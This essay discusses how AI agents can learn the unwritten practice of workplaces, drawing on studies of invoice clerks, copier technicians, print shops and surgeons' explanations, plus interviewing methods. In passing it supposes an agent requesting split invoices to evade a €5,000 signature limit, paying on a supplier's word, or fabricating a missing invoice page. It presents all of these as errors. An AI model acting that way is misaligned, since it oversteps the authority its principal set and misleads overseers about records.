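# AI agents in workflows that nobody can fully describe

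## Work that nobody can fully describe, and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually running on a language model, that uses tools to take actions over many steps for someone else. Its tools might be a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment page. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Principals often hand over a workflow, which is the sequence of steps, checks and handovers that gets a recurring piece of work done, such as approving expenses or admitting patients to a ward. Organisations write down parts of their workflows. Much of the rest is tacit practice, which people follow but do not, or cannot readily, state. An agent that takes over such work receives the written part and an instruction, but it has to get the unwritten part right too.

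A hypothetical firm makes kitchen fittings and receives about four hundred invoices a month, which three clerks handle. The written procedure fits on one page: match each invoice to the purchase order and the delivery note, get a manager's signature for anything above €5,000, and pay on the thirtieth day. The head of finance gives an agent access to the invoice mailbox, the accounts and the bank, and tells it to pay suppliers "as we usually do".

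What the office usually does differs from the page in at least four ways. The clerks pay one small haulage company within a week, because it nearly went bankrupt two winters ago and the firm depends on it. The senior clerk occasionally sets aside an invoice that doesn't look right to her, and she is usually right. No single person knows the whole route that repair bills take. One clerk hears from the warehouse foreman whether the repair worked, another tracks credits the repair company owes, and the third knows which department's budget bears the cost. When a machine is down and the spare part costs more than €5,000, the clerks ask the supplier for two smaller invoices to avoid waiting for the signature. An agent could follow the page exactly and still depart from the usual practice in all four cases.

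### What people know and cannot say

Discussions of tacit knowledge usually start from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who observed in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to ride but cannot tell how he keeps his balance. Polanyi's explanation was that while we attend to a whole, we rely on particulars that we are not attending to, and that a particular loses its meaning if we turn our whole attention to it. The senior clerk reads an invoice in this way. She takes in the layout, sum, date and wording together, and if somebody asks her which of them led to her judgment, none of them alone looks like much of a reason.

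Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether the "cannot" in Polanyi's phrase means that people cannot tell everything at one time or that they can never tell it. The sociologist Harry Collins answered, in effect, that it depends on the kind of knowledge, and he distinguished three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if somebody took the trouble. The haulage company's early payment is an example. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains, as when a clerk types on the number pad without looking up from the paper. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life. In the office, it includes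 knowing how far an invoice from a particular supplier, in a particular trade, can differ from the order and still be close enough, or how sharp a payment query can be before it gives offence. Collins gives the example of a master baker. He argues that machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

According to Collins, people could in principle write down relational and somatic knowledge. They can easily make relational knowledge explicit, a bit at a time. Describing somatic knowledge takes scientific study, and the description may be useless to the person who has the skill. For example, Polanyi gave a formula for the curve a cyclist must steer to correct a given lean. No human rider could apply it, though a robot perhaps could. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make collective knowledge explicit. Taber (2013), in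 *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, doubts this last claim. He argues that if people can pick up the cues to what is fitting, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine.

Thornton raises an objection that matters more to the invoice office than that dispute, which is that Collins confuses the task with a person's knowledge of it. A skilled typist's ability is tacit for the typist even if an engineer has built a machine that types. Similarly, it hardly helps an agent with invoices due on Friday that science could one day describe what the senior clerk sees. The agent needs to find out what someone in this office can say this week. By that test relational knowledge hardly counts as tacit, and Taber agrees, because the person who has it knows it explicitly and the other person is simply ignorant of it. The agent can learn about the haulage company's early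 payment, for example, by asking one good question.

Nobody can tell the kinds apart by looking. Collins notes that they mostly occur together and all feel the same to the person acquiring them. The senior clerk's ability to spot a bad invoice probably draws on a few facts about suppliers that she has never mentioned, long practice in reading invoices, and a sense of what is normal in the trade.

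### Why nobody has stated the process

It is therefore more useful to ask why part of the process is unstated. There are four common reasons, and the agent should act differently for each.

Some knowledge goes undescribed because nobody has asked about it. The clerks, for example, have had no occasion to mention that they pay the haulage company early. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for letting employees' AI assistants share what they have learned at work, says that when workplace knowledge goes unshared, it is mostly because people don't know who could use it, nothing prompts them to pass it on, and they are busy. In these cases the agent should ask, but it has to find the right question. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a "mismatched salience" between laboratories, in which the experienced experimenter doesn't realise that the newcomer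 needs telling and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. If the agent asks "Is there anything else I should know?", the clerks will probably say no. It does better to read two years of payments first, notice that the haulage company was always paid within the week, and ask whether that should continue.

Asking helps much less where the practitioner cannot say what she does. If the agent presses the senior clerk for a rule, she may well supply one, but it may be a poor guide to her own decisions. Taber recalls Guy Claxton's warning that a schoolchild with no theory of why water evaporates will work out something sensible during the interview, which the researcher then reports as a conception the child already had. "Round sums are suspicious" could be a similar answer, and the agent would apply it to four hundred invoices a month. The clerk's decisions are better evidence than her explanations.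 The agent can study the invoices she stopped in the past, show her new ones, and note which she stops. It can continue to treat any pattern it finds as a guess.

People learn from one another in much this way. For about twenty years, no Western laboratory could match a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. A Glasgow team succeeded in the summer of 1999, after its members had visited Moscow and a Moscow physicist had twice come to work at their apparatus. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not been passed on in writing. Sundaresan holds that AI memory systems cannot capture somatic and collective knowledge. That is plausible for a store of notes, but it seems too strong for an agent that can imitate a practice and take correction without stating the rule. Even for such an agent, files and corrections may not be as good as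 a week in the laboratory.

The repair bills pose a different problem, because each clerk can describe her own part well. *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System* (Tsoukas, 1996) argues that no one person has, or could have, all the knowledge a firm uses. If the agent interviews only one of the three clerks, it will get a true account that leaves out two-thirds of the process and doesn't show where the gaps are. It should follow a few repair bills from arrival to payment, ask each clerk about her own part, and then take the combined account back to all three, because disagreements about who hands what to whom come out only at that point. The combined account will still have gaps, since, as Tsoukas adds, nobody can fully specify in advance which practical knowledge will matter, or when and where. The agent therefore also needs to know whom to ask when a bill is unlike any it has seen.

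Nobody has mentioned the split invoices for spare parts because splitting them gets round a spending limit. People's reasons for hiding such practices are not necessarily bad. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein placed three students as ordinary line workers in a very large mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see almost everything. Workers responded by hiding what they did, using codes and other methods that took extra effort. Some of what they hid was productive, and in a field experiment, production lines that got a little more privacy performed better. A hidden practice may well be a good one, but the factory results don't show whether clerks should get round a spending limit.

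In the invoice office, the agent can't take either the records or the clerks' answers at face value. The accounts show two unremarkable invoices of €2,900, and a clerk whom the agent questions directly has every reason to repeat the written procedure. Inference does harm if the agent concludes from thirty past examples that splitting is what "we usually do" and starts requesting split invoices itself. The office's habit doesn't give the agent permission, because the signature limit belongs to the firm and only someone with authority over it can waive it. The agent should hold such payments for the signature and ask the head of finance what should happen when an urgent part costs more than €5,000. If she asks why the question has come up, the agent should tell her what it found.

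### How this differs from a missing fact

Work that nobody can fully describe is harder than an ordinary underspecified task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context are not enough to determine the intended sequence of actions. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests, which could mean paying them, rejecting them, notifying the user or asking for confirmation. The agent pays the overdue ones, but it should have shown the user the pending requests and asked how to handle them. The paper's general lesson is that an agent should seek clarification or defer the action when several readings remain open.

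The advice works because the user knows what she wants. If the head of finance writes "pay this from the project account" and the firm has two project accounts, she can say which one she means. "As we usually do" is also an underspecified request, at least when the agent receives it. (For the senior clerk it is a complete instruction; as She and colleagues point out, underspecification depends on context as well as wording.) But here the head of finance has no definite sequence of actions in mind that a question could bring out. She wants the suppliers paid without complaints. If the agent asks her how the office treats repair bills, she may recite the page or describe how things went when she was a clerk, and either way the agent will think the matter is settled. One correct answer isn't enough either. An account number stays valid until somebody changes it, but a practice also has to cover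 next month's invoice, which may resemble none of the earlier ones.

### What the agent can do

At any point the agent can infer the practice from evidence, ask about it, take a reversible step and show it to someone, or stop.

Inference takes none of the staff's time and works when the records are clear, as they are for the haulage company's payment dates. It fails where the records are thin or where they include past practices the principal would not approve. Asking takes up somebody's time and works only if the person can answer. When they can't, a reversible step often helps, because people who cannot describe a practice can frequently still see when someone has got it wrong. The agent can prepare Friday's payments as a draft, mark the six places where it guessed, and let the clerks check the list. The senior clerk will object to an invoice for reasons she could not have given beforehand.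 The agent must not release any payments before this check, because money that has left the bank is hard to get back. Stopping is right when a mistake would be serious and nobody who can settle the matter is available, but it also has consequences. If the agent holds the haulage company's invoice until the head of finance returns from holiday, it has in effect decided to pay late.

A single batch of payments may call for all four. But an agent can choose among them only if it notices that there is a choice to make, and a capable agent may well not notice.

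One reason an agent doesn't notice missing information is that the written record looks complete. Every invoice has a number, a sum and a due date, every field in the payment form accepts a value, and the bank confirms each transfer. The haulage company's phone call comes three weeks later and goes to a clerk rather than the agent. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, attribute the same problem in coding agents to environments that give no sign that anything is missing.

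General competence can make matters worse. A language model has absorbed a great deal of text about how accounts departments work, so when a description of the work includes the word "usually", the agent fills in what firms usually do. The result reads well, but the text never covered what this firm does. Collins and Thorne (2026) make a similar argument about science in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They argue that language models learn from the written literature and miss what closed groups of experts settle in conversation. Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists why they would not follow up a competently written paper by a physics professor. Their reasons, such as never having heard of the journal or finding the style wrong in ways hard to pin down, rested largely on what they had absorbed as members of a small community. The agent in this office is somewhat better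 placed because it can read the mailbox, and Collins and Thorne count email between colleagues as a continuation of conversation.

The agent can also look for gaps before it sees a sign of one. If it compares two years of actual payments with the one-page procedure, it will find the haulage company, and quite possibly the pairs of invoices just under €5,000, but it will miss the invoice that the senior clerk stopped by phone before anyone entered it in the accounts.

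## Clerks and copier technicians: what written procedures leave out

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) follows a single bill through an accounting office that paid suppliers for several sites of a large corporation. Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), taped the staff at work in the summer of 1979 because people tend to make their work sound more orderly when they describe it in interviews. A researcher in the room can also hear things that the accounts don't record, such as a phone call that stops an invoice.

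The office's procedure had seven steps. The purchasing department issues an order and sends a copy to the accounting office, which keeps it in a temporary file. The receiving department ticks off the goods as they arrive and sends a copy of its list. When the supplier's invoice comes, a clerk matches the three papers, checks prices, quantities and tax, starts the payment, and files everything behind a copy of the cheque.

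Then a past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The order itself was missing. The receiving department had ticked off all eight items, but the paid file held invoices only for items 3 and 8, and the supplier said that paying for 6 and 7 would settle everything. The records showed no payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, yet nobody was asking for the money.

The clerk and her supervisor at first agreed that there must be another payment somewhere. The supervisor went through the supplier's whole paid folder while the clerk rechecked the papers they already had. She remembered someone at the supplier telling her that the number on the invoice meant it was the third bill for the order. She had already counted three, so there might not be another. Then she noticed that the paid invoice for item 8 was only page two. It included $117 in tax, far too much for three units at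 $156. Page one must have listed the four missing items, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page one.

An agent with the seven steps and the file would have got stuck at the matching step, because there was no order to match. A less strict agent might have added up the file and reported that the company owed money for six items. It might also have paid for items 6 and 7 on the supplier's word. The sum would have been right, but the office's controls exist to prevent payments made on that basis. Today's agents can search a folder and check the tax faster than the supervisor could, but this agent would not have known about the remark on the phone, and it would have had no reason to keep looking once the rules had produced an answer.

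The clerks Suchman studied used "procedure" to mean something closer to a partial list of possible actions, together with an idea of how the finished file should look, whereas a computer scientist means a fixed sequence of steps. Once the clerks knew what had really happened, they paid as though the record were complete and filled in the papers afterwards. Suchman denies that this was fakery, and the order of events supports her, because the clerks established the history before asking for the real page. An agent told to "complete the file" could easily generate its own page one.

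The finished file is also poor training material for an agent. With page one in place, the file looks as if the seven steps simply followed one another, so an agent that learns the job from closed files will learn only the seven steps. Suchman describes one episode, which she calls suggestive, and doesn't count how many invoices go straight through. Perhaps most do, but those invoices would hardly require a supervisor.

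### Faults the manual did not cover

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at PARC, studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's large office copiers in the 1980s and published the results as *Talking About Machines* (1996). Xerox gave them manuals full of decision trees, which told them what to test and then whether to run another test or replace a part. Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* traces the format to the years after the Vietnam War, when the supply of technicians with military training ran out and Xerox planned to hire less skilled people. The company soon dropped that plan but kept the manuals, which gave instructions without reasons. Technicians who used them tried to work out what each test was for.

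Geiger (2008), in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, a review of the book, notes that the only copier technicians who used the manuals were novices and those who had run out of other ideas, and that technicians did much of their diagnosis by touch and sound. They did value the circuit diagrams, which helped them reason from cause to effect.

Orr recorded one technician telling his colleagues about a copier that kept crashing with the error code E053. The cause was a short circuit in a dicorotron, one of four parts that control the electric fields that make the copy. On older machines, such a short burned out a circuit board. Xerox had improved the board, so the machine now shut down and displayed a code that could mean many things. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace, but not the dicorotrons. Two technicians searched for the fault for four hours before they ran the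 machine long enough for a second code, F066, to appear beside the first. The entry for that code pointed them directly to the faulty part.

The technicians called these war stories. They told them over breakfast and in front of broken machines, where recounting what had happened so far helped them fit scattered facts into an explanation. An agent with only the manual would have replaced the listed parts one after another while the copier went on crashing. It might well also have started from the wrong facts by relying on the customer's report. One technician instead checked the wastepaper bin first, because the bad copies were there. About half the faults came from how people used the machines, so replacing parts would not have fixed them.

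*Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) generalises from Orr's fieldwork. It argues that people usually work in ways fundamentally different from those described in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions, yet organisations rely on these descriptions when they try to improve the work. Brown and Duguid call the official version canonical. According to Cox's review of the later literature, they stressed how communities of practice, groups of people who learn a job from one another, improvise where the canonical version doesn't work. Copier repair is a favourable case for this argument. Xerox had designed the model Orr studied for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, and customers ran some machines at six or seven times that rate, so new faults kept appearing. Where the work changes slowly, a manual may describe it much more accurately.

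Technicians could write down much of what the manuals lacked. In 1991 PARC researchers showed technicians an AI system for diagnosing faults. The technicians found it ingenious but of little use because it covered only faults that everyone could already fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and helped to vet. One tip advised loading coated paper with the curl down in Tray 3, "contrary to what we have been taught". Two months into an early French trial, forty technicians with Eureka were spending about 10% less on parts and 10% less time on repairs than forty similar technicians without it.

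Collins would call these tips relational knowledge, which people can state once they have a reason to. An agent could use them immediately, but it would also need a way to learn about unusual faults that aren't in the database yet.

### Two versions of a print job

A technician can work without opening the manual, but a contract obliged printers at a British company to use software that embodied the official version of their work. *Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) calls the company Establishment Printers. The company had taken over a government department's printing at three sites, one in London and two in the north of England. Under the contract, it had to record each job on the shop floor in real time, and the department reviewed the reports every month.

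Jobs came in at short notice and in all sizes, and the operators kept them moving with constant small adjustments. Each operator had an in-tray arranged by delivery date but often took jobs in a different order. An operator might start a run of several thousand plain copies, then scan and crop the next few jobs while the machine was busy. Staff began regular jobs before the order arrived. Anyone nearby could hear from a change in a machine's pitch that its paper was running out, and would refill it if the operator was elsewhere. One northern site had a window between the shop floor and the counter where Mary served customers. When the floor got too busy, someone would look up at her, and she would nod and take the job.

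The recording system, PRINTFLOW PF2, could not record most of this. Operators had to key in their identity and the job number when they started a process and again when they finished. The system allowed only one operator per process and one process at a time, on jobs that the office had already registered. A job that someone had started early had no number, so it could not be logged. An operator who scanned pages during a long run could not log the scanning. When three people worked on a job, they had to agree which of them to record as having done it, and the other two might appear idle. Anyone who took over a colleague's machine at lunchtime had to log the work under the colleague's name, so the record did not show the colleague's lunch break. Logging two copies took about as long as logging twenty thousand.

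The London staff coped by using the system's own features. One let them pool small jobs, but it divided the materials equally, so a job on white paper could be assigned 0.09 sheets of blue. They used another to log overlapping work after it was done. The site worked overtime every week, and in six months it cleared its in-trays within the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of action for three days. The northern sites stopped using the keypads. Operators wrote the details on the paper docket that travelled with each job, and one administrator typed them all in at the end of the day or the next morning.

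Suppose the company had asked an agent to schedule the work and given it PF2's model of a print job. The agent would have held back any job without a number and given an operator no other work during a long run. If it had checked this plan against PF2's database, it would have found jobs that each had one operator and went through one process after another. The records would have matched the model because the staff could enter jobs only in the form it allowed.

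Bowers and colleagues grant that a system like PF2 could be reasonable if the printer counted the extra work as a cost before bidding. The department wanted to see what it was paying for, so an agent at this company could not just side with the shop floor and drop the records. It could take over the administrator's typing, which would save an hour or two, provided it did not present times from a paper docket as times the system had captured live.

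### Plans as resources

Suchman's thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), offers a theory of why work differs from written procedures in this way. Suchman argues that people act in response to their circumstances, and that a plan is one of the resources they use in doing so. She was opposing a view then common in cognitive science, that a plan comes before an action and can prescribe it in any amount of detail. On that view, a manual with gaps just needs more steps. Her example is a canoeist who studies a stretch of rapids and decides on a route. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position at the top, but once she is in the water, she responds to the current.

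Suchman denied that a plan is a model of action in the strict sense, in which the model's parts match the parts of the thing it represents, as they do in a model of DNA. Steps 4 and 5 in the accounting office idealise an afternoon that also included a phone call, a search through a folder and some tax arithmetic. Adding those to the procedure would make it longer without preparing anyone for the next odd invoice.

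Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, which was co-written by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, attacked this school of thought. They took the school to be claiming that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and that no model built from symbols can explain how people cope with a fast-changing world. They disputed both claims, arguing that a system that works with symbols can also observe its surroundings and change its plan. Clancey, in *Situated Action*, objected that they were treating the plans people write down and read as the same sort of thing as the processes in people's brains.

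In *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), Suchman complains that people usually reduce her argument to the self-refuting claim that generalisation is impossible. She accepts that general formulations exist and are useful, and asks how people produce them and make them work on a particular occasion.

Vera and Simon have the better argument about what machines can do. Suchman wrote in her 1983 paper that full automation of office work was "neither possible nor desirable", but AI agents now revise their plans routinely, and the claim that it is impossible now looks much weaker. Her account of what a procedure is still holds. The clerk changed her mind about the missing payment because of something the supplier had told her and a page number she happened to notice. An agent that has only the manual would have neither piece of information, however good it is at replanning.

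### Who chooses the categories

One way to fill the gaps in written procedures is to make people state more of what they are doing. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores had tried this with The Coordinator, a message system for offices. Senders chose a label for each message, such as "request" or "promise", from a short menu, and the program tracked who had committed to what by when. The menu came from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a form of action.

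Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, objected that labeling an utterance at the start fixes its meaning too early, because people often settle what it means only as the conversation goes on. She also saw in the labels "an agenda of discipline and control". She used the term "technologies of accountability" for systems of this sort, which produce records that one person can later use to hold another to account, much like a bookkeeper's ledger. Field reports suggested that users adopted the parts of The Coordinator that suited them and ignored the rest.

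Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, turned the ledger into an argument for standard records. His grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, taking in money when he sold something and spending it when he bought something, but this stopped working as the business grew. Nobody can run a company of ten thousand people in which everyone keeps accounts in their own way, and Winograd thought the same held for commitments. He conceded that explicit labels had worked much better for engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also conceded that the people who do the work have to help design the representation, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters to them.

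Suchman replied that she had never doubted that categories are useful. She asked who defines them and for whom. Winograd had written of interactions that are effective "within an organization". To her, that sounded like a manager's view, as if everyone in an organisation wanted the same thing. Even if a system worked well, she would still ask whose idea of working well it served.

Both have a point about the invoice office. Three clerks who share the repair bills would benefit from one agreed list of open credits, and they should have a say in what goes on it. Winograd had also argued that programs need fully defined categories because nobody knew how to build programs without them. Language models have changed that part of the dispute, since an agent can now read "I'll see what I can do by Thursday" without a label. But if the agent then enters a deadline in a task tracker, it has turned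 a vague answer into a promise, and the person who gave the answer may find out only when she misses the date.

### Work that nobody counts

Sociologists call much of what the procedures in these studies left out "articulation work". The term comes from Anselm Strauss and means the work of fitting other work together: settling who takes which job, handing it over at a good moment, and getting things back on course when something goes wrong. Mary's nod through the window and the supervisor's trade with the supplier are both examples. Invisible work is work that the people who pay for it or judge it don't see or don't count. The two often overlap, but not always. Scanning pages, for example, is ordinary printing work, and it became invisible only because PF2 could not record it.

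An agent that takes over the visible tasks can accidentally remove this work. If it handled all the copying at the counter, a manager looking at PF2's reports might conclude that the site no longer needed Mary, because the reports would not show how often she had helped the shop floor.

Suchman warned in 1995 that asking people about their invisible work and writing it down has drawbacks. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Making Work Visible*, one of her examples is airline ground staff, who track planes to coordinate with one another. Management uses the same tracking to evaluate them. The staff have some leeway to reconcile the schedule with what it takes to get a plane off the ground, and a new tracking system can change how much leeway they have. Suchman also found that people at a distance from a job tend to describe it badly. Lawyers at one firm had a naive picture of a task their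 paralegals did, which required a lot of interpretation.

Xerox's technicians understood the risk of revealing how they worked. One told a researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual, because Xerox's quality inspectors might take them as a sign of nonstandard service. He then produced a separate sheet of tips that he used for difficult repairs. When technicians in Colorado got two-way radios to consult one another on the road, they insisted that managers must not listen in, and the district manager backed them. After six months the technicians were sure that the radios helped with diagnosis, spare parts and training newcomers. According to Brand, head office concluded that Xerox could now employ fewer technicians.

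An agent that interviews staff and reads their messages is asking for the equivalent of the technician's second sheet. People who have been through something like the radio episode have good reason to recite the manual instead. The agent should tell them beforehand who will read what they say, and let them correct its account before anyone else relies on it. For most purposes, its notes need to describe the practice but not name the people involved. The agent still can't hide the split invoices from its principal, or promise on its own authority that nobody will use the notes to judge staff or cut jobs. In Colorado, the district manager promised the technicians that managers would stay off the radio, and the head of finance would have to make a similar promise to the invoice office.

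## Surgeons and office experts: what people leave out when asked to explain their work

Even a clerk who trusts the agent and wants to help will leave out much of what she does when she explains her work to it. The best measurements of how much people omit come from surgery, where experts explain procedures to trainees as part of the job.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California while each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then asked them to describe the procedure again from memory and add anything they had missed. They then used cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for drawing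 out the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. The interviewer reviewed the films and asked each surgeon prepared questions about what they had been thinking.

From these interviews, the team compiled a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard a surgeon can push the camera without causing harm. They checked what each surgeon had said on film against both lists. They scored the steps twice, first crediting any mention of what to do, then only explanations of how to do it.

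| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later experiment at the same university, examined how experts teach a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Three experts taught the procedure on film, and the team interviewed three more surgeons before settling on a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

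People often estimate that experts leave out about 70% when they explain their work. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, for example, gives that figure for the decisions that medical experts fail to describe to novices. It roughly fits the decisions in both experiments, although the neck procedure had only five decisions. It is too high for actions, since the surgeons left out about half, unless an action counts as described only when the surgeon also explains how to do it. The problem is probably not limited to surgery. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) says that research in a variety of fields suggests that experts often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions.

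In the invoice office, the instruction "match the invoice to the delivery note" covers what to do but not how to do it, which includes knowing that screws sold by weight never come to exactly the number ordered.

In the 2014 experiment, experts described 44% of the steps when the interviewer simply let them talk, and 66% once the interviewer prompted them. So an interviewer who asks better questions can recover a good deal of what a teacher leaves out. Every item on Sullivan and colleagues' lists came from something a surgeon had said in an interview, so the lists omit anything that none of the surgeons could put into words, and the percentages don't show how much of that there was. Sullivan and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they explain the omissions by saying that practice makes a skill automatic, so that experts have "literally lost access" to parts of it.

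A fuller account seems to help learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to either the usual lesson on the neck procedure or one based on interviews with six trauma surgeons. On a plastic model, the group given the interview-based lesson scored 17.75 out of 19, and the other group scored 15.14. The raters did not know which lesson each person had received. But their checklist came from the same interviews as the new lesson, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught that lesson, so the difference probably overstates the benefit. The two groups did about equally well on a written test of knowledge.

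### Reasons people make up

People also add things that were never part of their thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often just name a cause that sounds plausible, much as an onlooker would.

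The passers-by had no practised skill at telling identical stockings apart, so the experiment doesn't show that the senior clerk is equally wrong about invoices. It does suggest avoiding "why" questions. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, warn that these questions can lead people to give elaborate explanations that have little to do with how they reasoned. The interviewer then believes that the people interviewed know more about their own thinking than they do.

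The agent should therefore ask the senior clerk what she looked at and what she did next, and go easy on why. She may misremember that too, but the agent can check some of it against the mailbox. (Whether an answer is worth asking for when it may be unreliable is a separate calculation.)

### One difficult case at a time

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, developed a way of interviewing people about past events that he and his colleagues called the critical decision method. The interviewer picks a real but unusual incident in which experience made the difference. Klein and MacGregor explain that in routine cases the expert's knowledge has become automatic, so questions bring out little, while in a wholly new situation the expert is a novice like anyone else. They say expertise becomes visible between these extremes, where it is "stretched far enough".

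The interview then goes through four stages:

1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident, usually from the past three months. It should be one that a less experienced person might have handled badly. Mistakes are useful too.
2. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible, which makes the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator.
3. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see or hear at each point. It often helps if the expert draws a map.
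4. The interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks about each moment when the expert's view of the situation changed, and then about each moment when the expert could have acted differently.

Klein's team found that experienced commanders rarely reported weighing one option against another. They recognised a situation as typical of something they knew, and that brought a course of action to mind. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He considered the usual harness and realised it wouldn't work, then rejected a second standard piece of equipment. Next he thought of a ladder belt, ran through the rescue in his mind and used it. He never compared the three. If an interviewer had asked for his options and criteria, he might well have supplied both, but they wouldn't have described how he made the decision.

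The agent could use this method with the senior clerk. Suppose it sees from the mailbox that in March she stopped an invoice from the company that plates the firm's door handles, and that the company withdrew it the same day. When the agent asks her what happened, she says the invoice looked odd, so she phoned them. The agent drafts a timeline for her to correct: the invoice arrived on 11 March, she opened it at ten, and she phoned after lunch. It asks what she noticed at ten, and she remembers that the platers always bill at the end of the month. It asks what happened before lunch, and she says she went down to the warehouse about something else and saw a pallet of handles by the door, waiting to go back to the platers. The agent asks what would have persuaded her to pay, and she says an email from the platers about a new billing date.

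The agent has got from "it looked odd" to two cues. It can check billing dates in the mailbox, but it can't see the pallet, so someone in the warehouse will have to tell it about returned goods. It also has only one incident to go on, and Klein and MacGregor caution that vivid and recent events come to mind most easily. Before relying on either cue, the agent should look at other invoices she stopped, and at a larger number of invoices she paid even though they came on an unusual date.

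### Sitting at the next desk

An interview about March depends on what the clerk remembers of March. Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt's contextual inquiry, a method used by software designers, avoids this by interviewing workers at their desks while they work. Like an apprentice, the designer watches the clerk deal with real invoices, stops her when she does something he doesn't understand, and says what he thinks is going on so that she can correct him. An ethnographer in the accounting office would mostly have watched, but the designer asks questions while the clerk is still handling the invoice.

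When the senior clerk moves an invoice out of Friday's batch, an agent can ask her what she saw on it, but it can't see her look up when the foreman walks past. If it asked about every invoice, she would soon switch it off, so it should ask only about those she handles differently from how it expected.

### Comparing three invoices

People who can't describe what they look for can often say how two things differ. In the 1950s, the American psychologist George Kelly built a method on this, called the repertory grid. The interviewer shows someone three examples and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The answer gives a scale with two ends, which Kelly called a construct. After several comparisons, the person rates every example on every scale, and the interviewer looks for examples with similar ratings.

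The agent might show the senior clerk two invoices that she paid and one that she stopped. If she says that the first two come from "people who know how we order", the agent should ask her to describe the third in her own words. Klein and MacGregor point out that the method tends to produce merely logical opposites. The logical opposite of "ambiguous" is "unambiguous", but the person may mean "things I understand". Similarly, the clerk's opposite of "people who know how we order" might be "somebody new in their office", which the agent can look for in an email signature.

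The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly. Ten invoices make 120 sets of three, and forty make 9,880, so the agent has to choose among them. Invoices that look alike but that she treated differently are probably the most useful. Nisbett and Wilson's warning still applies, because she may name a real difference that didn't affect her decision. The agent can check this by using her scales to predict what she will do with next week's invoices.

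### From software analysts to AI interviewers

Software analysts have long had the same problem. They have to find out what a program must do before anyone builds it, a task they call requirements elicitation, and they use interviews, visits and comparisons like these. Anything a client leaves out of the description will be missing from the program, and analysts usually learn about it when people object to a prototype.

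Good interviewing takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis of the colonoscopy took about 30 hours. Militello (2026) reviews three decades of work, including a simplified set of these methods for practitioners with no training in psychology. In the handbook *Protocols for CTA*, analysts start by reading manuals and technical reports, so that they know the field before they take up an expert's time. An agent can do that reading in minutes and transcribe interviews as they happen, so most of the time still needed is the staff's.

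Researchers have begun to test language models as interviewers. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had a chatbot conduct 33 simulated interviews with people who wanted a piece of software. It made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do and drew out a large part of the requirements.

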